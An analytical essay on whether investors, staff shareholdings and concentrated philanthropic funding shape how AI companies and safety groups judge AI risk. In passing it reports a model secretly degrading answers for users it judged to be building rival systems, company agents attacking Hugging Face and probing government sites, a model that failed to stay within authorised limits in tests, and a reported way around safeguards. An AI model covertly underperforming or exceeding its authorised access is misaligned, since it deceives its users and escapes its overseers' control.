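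The financial cost of restricting Claude Mythos is harder to estimate. Anthropic gave up some sales between April and June, but it offered the model to about 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries, and exclusivity may have made it more desirable. When Anthropic released the related Fable 5 in June, it included a hidden safeguard that made the model's answers worse if it appeared to be helping someone develop a rival frontier system. After researchers found this in the documentation, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. A restriction on helping rivals is hard to classify as a safety decision, because the company would have wanted it even without safety concerns.

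OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training again, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

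OpenAI hasn't disclosed what these decisions cost. A month later it cut its fundraising target by about a third and lowered the valuation it was seeking. Investors may have been punishing it for caution, or responding to a wider market fall. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 had by then fallen about 10 per cent from its peak, as investors worried about how much the industry was spending. OpenAI badly needed investors' money, yet it withheld a flagship model just before asking for it, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the influence theory predicts. The incidents are the obvious explanation for OpenAI's caution, and they might have frightened investors more than any delay.

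### Where Anthropic and its investors disagree

Anthropic does not appear to have softened its position on exporting chips to China after November 2025, when Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei had long wanted to stop the sales, and in the spring of 2025 Nvidia had accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Two months after the investment agreement, Amodei told an audience in Davos that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

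This is the clearest failure of the influence theory in Anthropic's record, because the theory predicts both when a change should occur and in which direction. Anthropic may still be acting in its own interest. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and it depends less on Nvidia than most developers do because it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Amazon's position on chips is closer to Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, which would help cloud companies get scarce chips. Anthropic had taken its position well before that, so their agreement looks like a coincidence of interests.

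They disagree more about regulation. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon and Google urged the Senate to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, according to the Financial Times, while Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. Anthropic later endorsed a California law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. Its record from 2024 is less clear. It asked California's legislators to weaken an earlier bill by removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred and a requirement that cloud companies check their customers' identities. Critics see Amazon's influence in the second request, which the company would have welcomed. But Anthropic had its own commercial reasons to want a milder bill, and it eventually decided that the amended version was probably worth having.

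On 30 November 2026 Amodei went further and called for regulators who could block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Rules like these would bind Anthropic, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to escape regulation. They might also benefit Anthropic, since slower development favours whichever company is ahead, and Mowshowitz thought in the autumn that Anthropic had the best model on the market.

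Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with no vote, once appeared to push for more caution than Anthropic wanted. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive triggered the ban by taking the White House a report of a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also raised the alarm. Amazon had helped take Anthropic's best product off the market, perhaps out of real concern or perhaps to help its own competing models. The government lifted the restrictions in late June.

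Political donations show how much AI investors and AI developers can disagree. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes restrictive AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised that month, but the political consequences may be larger than the financial ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government procurement, and could affect its employees' visas. At least in 2026, the government punished Anthropic for its views on risk much more visibly than any investor did.

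### Comparing companies by owner

Companies that don't raise money from outside investors have changed their statements too. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition. Meta opened its Llama models to the American military in November 2024. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, a year after arguing that releasing models openly made the world safer. Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and registered xAI as a company that same month.

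| Company | Who was paying | A move away from caution | A move towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside investors | Altman opposes approval before release (2025) | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |
| Anthropic | Outside investors, then also the public | Drops its commitment to pause (2026) | Delays its next model (2026) |
| xAI | Musk and outside investors | Enters the race Musk wanted to pause (2023) | Musk backs a California safety bill (2024) |
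| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google drops its weapons promise (2025) | Publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) |
| Meta | Its own revenue | Opens Llama to the military (2024) | Zuckerberg becomes warier of open release (2025) |

Every company in the table has moved both toward and away from caution, and the moves away don't depend on outside investors. This suggests that something the companies share, such as competition or the change of government in Washington, matters more than who owns them. But the table isn't enough to establish that, because giving up a promise about weapons, as Google did, is very different from giving up a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did, and different examples could make any of the five companies look steadily worse or better.

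Five companies are too few to tell us much, even with a perfect measure. Three relied on outside investors, and two on money from a parent company or their own products. Suppose only the three with outside investors had softened their language, the strongest pattern five cases could produce. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so if ownership made no difference, this pattern would still occur by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower before they take a result seriously.

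The calculation also wrongly assumes that the companies decide independently. Kaplan gave competitors' behaviour as a reason for changing Anthropic's policy, and GovAI expected others to follow Anthropic. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba would bring the number of companies to seven, but those two answer to a different government as well as to different owners.

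## Whether staff who own shares judge risk differently

Five or seven companies are too few for a good test, but they employ thousands of people, many of whom own shares in their employer. Some of these employees test models for dangerous abilities and advise on whether to release them, so their advice can affect the value of their shares.

### How staff shares work

A technology company usually promises a new employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, on top of her salary. The shares vest (become hers) in instalments, often over about four years, and if she leaves early she loses any that have not vested. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any shares vest, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

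Staff at a private company can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service. They could sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made staff shares much easier to sell. NPR's estimate of $232 billion for the company's 5,300 employees comes to about $44 million each, but that total may include the seven co-founders, who have more than $20 billion each. If it does, everyone else has less than $92 billion, an average of about $17 million, and early employees probably have far more than recent recruits.

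Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. The founders can't sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

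The plans reduce the risk of insider trading, so executives can discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. An employee on such a plan who sees an alarming test result can't sell before the news gets out. But the plans make share sales a poor guide to what insiders believe. A sale in March may have been decided in January, and anyone with most of her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares whatever she thinks of the danger.

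Suppose a safety researcher had Anthropic shares worth $10 million on the first day and sold a tenth of them, leaving her with $9 million. If releasing a new model would raise the share price by 2 per cent, she would gain $180,000. If the release went so badly that the shares became worthless, she would lose all $9 million. If she considered only her own money, she would favour the release whenever the chance of that loss was below about 2 per cent, however many other people a bad release would hurt.

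But if she thinks the disaster might kill her too, $180,000 is a very poor reason to take the risk. Her shares are therefore more likely to affect her estimate of the danger without her noticing than to make her knowingly accept it.

Wealth could also make staff bolder, because someone who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of stock has less to lose by quitting or annoying her manager. Staff who have pledged shares to charity gain less personally from a high share price, though they may still want one to benefit their chosen causes.

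### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had used vested shares to keep former staff quiet. In an exit letter that later became public, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units, its equivalent of shares. The employee had already earned these units, so they were not extra pay for silence.

Anyone who signed the agreement promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also had to keep its terms secret from everyone except their immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could take the units back. Neither promise had an end date. Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that the agreement forbade criticism "for the rest of their lives". Former staff could still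 give information to government agencies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman responded to Vox's report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested he had known.

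On 23 May OpenAI told former staff in a memo seen by CNBC that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove the promise not to criticise from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that OpenAI released former employees from the promise unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this covered a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his units, but he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

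The exit agreements are good evidence that a financial stake can affect what people say, but not that it affects what they believe. If owning shares had convinced former staff that OpenAI was behaving well, OpenAI would have had little need to stop them from criticising it, although lawyers sometimes put such clauses in exit papers as a matter of routine. The agreements also make the earlier public record hard to interpret, because a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI before May 2024 might have approved of it or might have signed an agreement not to criticise it.

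Twelve former staff did speak up later. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 they asked a judge for permission to support Elon Musk's case that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. But OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control only four months earlier, which gave the former staff a new reason to speak, regardless of what they had signed.

### What the public critics stood to lose

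In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of a loss of control over AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked that staff who warn of danger be protected from reprisals.

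Most of OpenAI's former staff could sign this letter at less risk than Kokotajlo had taken that spring, because OpenAI had just promised not to take back vested units. Current employees still risked their jobs and their unvested shares. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the group's public statements and suggested that other confidentiality agreements might explain this. Such agreements would limit what critics could reveal even if their shares were safe.

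In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories were opposing business that might have raised the value of their shares. However, they were objecting to how the military might use AI, and people can feel strongly about that without thinking AI might escape human control.

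The signatories of the largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", probably gave up the least by signing. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI developers published it on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

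Dario Amodei signed the open letter too, so Anthropic's staff had little reason to fear for their jobs. OpenAI issued a statement of support, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also wanted a way to slow the whole industry, which would threaten their shares less than a halt by their own employer alone.

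"Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence against the claim that people who own AI shares won't call AI dangerous in public. It is much weaker evidence that shares have no effect, because an employee could sign it without giving anything up. The roughly 1,200 signatories were also a small minority, since Anthropic alone had more than four times as many employees by November. Those who didn't sign may have been less worried, more cautious or busy.

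Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares had vested. The first would have vested two months later, at about the time of Anthropic's listing.

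Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI equity, but his warning went against that interest as well, because regulation or a loss of public trust would probably reduce its value. His sacrifice suggests he was sincere, though it can't show he was right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

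Coxon also claimed that senior people soften their language in the press but "express fear privately", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If he is right, their financial stakes may have changed what they say without removing their fear. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so his reply is better evidence of what a current employee felt free to say than Coxon's resignation is.

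People who speak out are unusual, though, so a few examples can't show how owning shares affects everyone else. Surveys at least include people who have never signed a letter or resigned in protest.

### What surveys of AI researchers can show

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed people who had recently written papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. About 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

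Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect if owning shares influenced their views. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 7 per cent of those in companies named hype and 9 per cent named jobs, compared with 4 per cent and 7 per cent of others. If their shares had made them uncritical enthusiasts, they would presumably worry less about hype than others do.

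Almost nobody in a company named environmental harm, and only 2 per cent of those at universities and research organisations did. The small difference might reflect employees overlooking a harm that their own employer causes. Company staff have an obvious interest in whether companies should need permission to train models on other people's work, but the sectors hardly differed on this question. Forty-three per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academics thought that companies should need explicit permission.

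Only 3.4 per cent of respondents gave existential risk as their main worry, and the paper doesn't break this figure down by sector. The survey would probably have missed a modest difference between sectors anyway. Even if everyone outside the universities and research organisations had worked for a company, company staff would have given only about 855 of the 3,718 written answers, and a gap of less than about 1.4 percentage points would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Someone can also think extinction is fairly likely and still worry most about misinformation.

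The survey AI Impacts published in January 2024 asked directly about human extinction, but O'Donovan and colleagues' account of it doesn't break down the answers by employer. They also criticise the question because they think asking experts for predictions hides how uncertain and varied the experts' views are.

Even a precise comparison by employer wouldn't isolate the effect of shares. Someone who works for a company may own no shares in it, and a professor may still own shares from an earlier job. Company researchers may also judge risk differently because they have seen unreleased models.

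It is hard to tell whether owning shares changes how staff judge risk, mainly because people choose their employers. Suppose academics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent on average, and one company attracts less worried people who put it at 6 per cent. There would be a gap of 4 percentage points even if owning shares changed nobody's mind. Now suppose a company with a reputation for safety attracts people who put the chance at 16 per cent, and owning shares gradually lowers their estimate to 10. There would be no gap, even though owning shares had lowered their estimate by 6 points. Coxon chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, so the second case is quite realistic.

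### Asking the same people before and after

A better study would ask the same people to estimate the risk several times, starting when they join and continuing after any of them leave. They would need to answer anonymously, because otherwise a change in someone's estimate might only mean that they felt safer speaking.

Vesting and selling should have different effects. An employee who expects her shares to vest next month already cares about the share price, so vesting may hardly change her estimate of the danger. But vesting lets her leave without losing those shares, so she may become more willing to criticise the company in public. Selling reduces how much she gains from a high share price, so if owning shares lowers people's estimates of the danger, selling should raise hers.

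However, people choose how much to sell, and those who are becoming worried may sell more. A rule that let some staff sell but not similar colleagues would help. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, someone who had joined 25 months earlier could sell but someone who had joined 23 months earlier couldn't, though the two probably had much the same experience of the company. But Anthropic had only a little over 800 employees, few of whom can have been so close to the cutoff, and those who sold had to keep at least 80 per cent of their shares.

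The listing offers a larger group to study, but employees all get permission to sell on roughly the same dates, so the effect of selling is hard to separate from the effect of news at the time. Researchers could partly allow for this by asking each employee to estimate the risk from her own company's models and from a rival's. General news about AI should change both estimates, whereas selling Anthropic shares should mainly change her estimate for Anthropic.

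Working for a company may affect how people judge its risks more than owning shares in it does. In the experiments on auditors and agents, taking a side biased people's private judgements even when they had nothing to gain. If the same happens at AI companies, employees' estimates of the danger should stay much the same after they sell all their shares, and change only after they leave.

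## Philanthropic funders and the organisations that study and check AI risk

Independent safety groups don't pay their staff in AI company shares, so they gain little when share prices rise. But most of these groups depend on grants, and a few philanthropists supply most of the money. A researcher whose group depends on one donor may have as much reason to be careful about what they say in public as an AI company employee with unvested shares.

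### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety by a wide margin. Most of the money for the grants it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

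*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, compares eleven funders. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and it may count some money twice because some funders give through other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
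| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders together | About $30 million | About $60 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. The expected fall depends partly on the bulletin's assumption that Longview, which advises large donors, will give as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation would become the third-largest funder.

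Coefficient Giving's own figures suggest a much lower share in 2024. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9 to $15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. This implies that they gave $450 to $750 million to AI safety, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent of that. The bulletin's figure is higher partly because it counts only eleven funders. The $168 million may also leave out some of Coefficient's grants for AI policy.

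Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from other sources, puts the share at about 55 per cent, but it assumes that Coefficient gives only $65 million a year to AI safety. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates 30 to 40 per cent. It reports $336 million first as Coefficient's total for AI safety since 2017 and later as its total for all causes since 2011. Both totals must be too low, because Coefficient committed more than that to AI safety in 2025 alone, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that it has directed over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

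Coefficient's share could therefore be between about a quarter and about three quarters, depending on the year and what counts as AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures had a "concentrated share" of the funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it admitted that it had been slow to recognise that technical safety research had become more valuable. When the largest funder makes a mistake like that, much of the field has to wait for it to correct the mistake.

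The share of Coefficient's money that comes from Good Ventures is also disputed. In late 2024 Oliver Habryka of LessWrong estimated it at about 95 per cent, and Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, said that was wrong. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. The growth rates in the same letter suggest that Good Ventures supplied roughly 85 per cent in 2024. Habryka's estimate isn't quite comparable, because he left out gifts that other donors would have made without Coefficient's advice.

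Few people decide how to spend this money. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser tells applicants that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

### The dispute over unspoken limits

Habryka argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's grantees learn unspoken limits. In his account, it favoured people unlikely to embarrass it, and grantees had to avoid strange or controversial claims, stay on good terms with its potential allies and keep away from anything Moskovitz disliked. Groups that didn't would gradually lose their funding. He also believed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party.

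Habryka said he had pieced this together from things he had heard and that some of it was speculation. He also had a personal stake, because his organisation, Lightcone, could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. But there are few written records of unspoken limits, so people who have worked close to the funder may be the only witnesses.

Another critic, more tolerant of political compromise, described a culture of checking with others before speaking publicly, and doubted that anyone deep in Open Philanthropy's circle could have produced the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Yet the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that statement, received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. If that figure is right, depending heavily on the funder didn't stop the center from issuing one of the best-known warnings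 about AI.

Muehlhauser replied in November 2024 that grantees often disagreed with Open Philanthropy and with each other, and sometimes argued for opposite policies. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected some major premise of its work, including the premise that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He also called the AI companies' precautions inadequate and said that people criticised the companies too rarely.

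Muehlhauser partly confirmed what Habryka had heard about politics. He said Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but that this fell far short of a ban on anything slightly conservative. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors, and he thought the shortage was of good projects rather than money. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could run them. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy stated publicly that some conservative groups with useful work on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures, which confirms that there is a limit, though a narrower one than Habryka believed.

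To show that criticism of AI companies was common, Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of 32 examples from Open Philanthropy staff and grantees, mostly social media posts. He called it a convenience sample, meaning his colleague had gathered whatever was easy to find. Habryka questioned whether one of the journalists listed had ever received Open Philanthropy's money. Muehlhauser checked and withdrew two entries, both by journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

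The remaining 30 entries show that some people criticised AI companies while they worked for Open Philanthropy or were funded by it, but not how many others kept quiet. If 30 per cent of grantees criticised AI companies, compared with 60 per cent of similar researchers with other funding, the grants would have kept half of the potential critics quiet, and Open Philanthropy could still fill a much longer list than this one. The list also mixes grantees with the funder's own staff, and six entries came from the same person.

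The list also leaves most of Habryka's complaint untested. He had said that Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman had already ruined relations between the two organisations. He thought it slightly risky to tell Anthropic to stop, and much riskier to be politically awkward or to criticise Moskovitz. Posts that attack AI companies can't show whether those last two things are risky. At least one entry criticised Anthropic's research, but that is much milder than telling the company to stop.

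Both sides have offered examples, but examples can only disprove claims that something is always or never true. To learn more, someone would have to run the difference-in-differences test on Open Philanthropy's grantees.

Grantees might censor themselves even if Open Philanthropy doesn't want them to. Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses about why it had turned a group down were wrong. The former head of CAIP, an American group that campaigned on AI policy, complained in 2025 that the main AI safety funders evaluate most applications without written criteria. He sent them his complaint in advance, and he says none of their corrections affected that point. A group that loses its grant without a clear explanation may conclude that it was too controversial, and other groups may conclude the same. Publishing criteria and reasons would make that mistake less likely.

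### What has changed since 2024

Some of Habryka's predictions have turned out wrong. In 2024 he guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money if it applied. Redwood develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Habryka may have been wrong at the time, or the funder may have changed since, as Berger wrote that it brought in an almost entirely new leadership team in 2025.

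In 2026 Habryka announced a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, with plans to give away around $20 million in its first round. Moskovitz was one of the programme's first funders, according to a fuller edition of the bulletin. So at least one person who had publicly criticised Moskovitz could still get money from him. But Habryka is unusually prominent, and a junior researcher who criticised Moskovitz might not get funded.

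Open Philanthropy also announced in 2024 that it was withdrawing from some areas of work. Habryka called this description misleading and said that Good Ventures had cut off groups associated with certain ideas or communities, however good their other work was. He thought Open Philanthropy could no longer support work on certain subjects, including whether AI systems might be sentient. Other funders have taken up that subject. Longview runs a fund for work on digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists the welfare of AI systems among its interests.

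*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a guide for donors, lists other areas that Open Philanthropy didn't fully fund. Only some of these gaps came from the funder's preferences. Many think tanks outside the United States refused its money because they didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation, and American law prevents foundations from giving to political campaigns. The guide also mentions research that Open Philanthropy considered too weak to support, such as most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an AI system might reason and choose.

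Coefficient now decides more often which organisations should exist. Muehlhauser writes that its staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start a new group, and that they closed an open call for applications to make time for this. He gives more specialised auditors and a credible scorecard for AI companies as examples of what is missing. Coefficient has also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A founder whom Coefficient recruits for a project it designed will probably share its views from the start, so it would have little need to influence her later.

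*Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, another AI safety group, describing the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had reason to be disappointed, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, but his description seems accurate.

### Funders with a stake in the companies

Good Ventures also donated $30 million to an AI developer, OpenAI, over three years from 2017, according to Newsio, and the grant came with a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, held the seat until 2021. Microsoft later invested far more without getting a vote on the board. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2017, so a donor could get a vote there relatively cheaply.

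The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI, but it may also have given the funder a reason to protect the relationship. Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy used to be very sensitive about criticism of AI companies. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight, though nobody can say how OpenAI would have developed without Karnofsky on its board.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was once Dario Amodei's roommate (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). He disclosed his conflict of interest when he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role, especially because of his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least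 for the time being".

One reader told Karnofsky that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. He replied that his conflict of interest was significant and wouldn't go away. His wife had no immediate plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He also said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, and that most of what he advocated would probably lower the value of her shares.

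In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, about a year before Anthropic removed the policy's commitment to pause. His disclosures are more candid than most, but readers still have to judge how far to discount his arguments. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also claims that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but this is hard to establish from outside because a funder can have unpublished internal rules.

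Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* valued the stake at $500 million. The move weakens their reason to want Anthropic to do well but doesn't remove it, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

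Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to the bulletin, the measures he wants to fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Several of these would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, which suggests that his investment hasn't shaped his philanthropy. He was also worried about AI ten years before he invested, so his views are more likely to have led to the investment than to have resulted from it.

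### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees may soon give far more to AI safety than Tallinn does. They have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity, and Anthropic's matching gifts could add about $53 billion, according to estimates published by TechCrunch and reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of its employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares is worth another $112 billion at the listing price.

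An essay from March 2026, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, argues that this money will favour work compatible with Anthropic's business. It predicts that staff will give to groups whose tests feed into Anthropic's safety policy or whose research improves its models, and that groups that want Anthropic to stop will get little. This could happen without any donor intending it, because Anthropic's employees hear the same arguments at work, share many friends and advisers, and own the same stock.

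One of the essay's predictions, which can be checked within five years, is that money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40 per cent of funding for AI safety nonprofits. If other funders kept giving about $1.8 billion a year, the total the bulletin's figures imply for 2026, Anthropic's donors would reach 40 per cent by giving $1.2 billion a year. That is only 1.6 per cent of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matching gifts. But many employees may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare, and most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

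The author also predicts that groups recommending binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than the field. This would be weaker evidence, because donors may honestly think such groups are ineffective. One reader suggested that Anthropic's hiring matters more than what happens to staff after they join. People who join mostly believe already that a careful company should build powerful AI, so they would probably have given to compatible groups even without owning shares. The effects on the field would be much the same, but the shares wouldn't have changed anyone's views.

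The author concedes that Anthropic's staff have varied opinions, and that employees of drug companies donate to those companies' critics. Governments and foundations outside effective altruism could also provide enough money to dilute Anthropic's. Someone who gives away her shares no longer gains when their price rises, although she may still own others. A recipient can sell donated shares at once. If it keeps them, its budget will depend on Anthropic's share price, which would be a serious problem for a group that evaluates Anthropic's models. Evaluators who accept such gifts could promise to sell the shares immediately.

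Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic has more control over it than over its employees' donations. The fund might give to nonprofits. It won't use any of its shares for lobbying or political donations, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026). This reduces the risk that the fund will buy political influence, but Anthropic could still pay the people who study it.

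A company can also control when its staff donate their shares. OpenAI let employees give vested shares to charity in 2021 and 2022, but not again until November 2025, which was about 18 months late according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

Groups that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff may already be choosing their words with those donors in mind. But they needn't fear having to repay the money if Anthropic fails, as some of FTX's grantees did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes one view that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares.

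### Who pays the evaluators and auditors

METR tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts computing credits and free access to their models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it has tried to avoid depending on any one donor.

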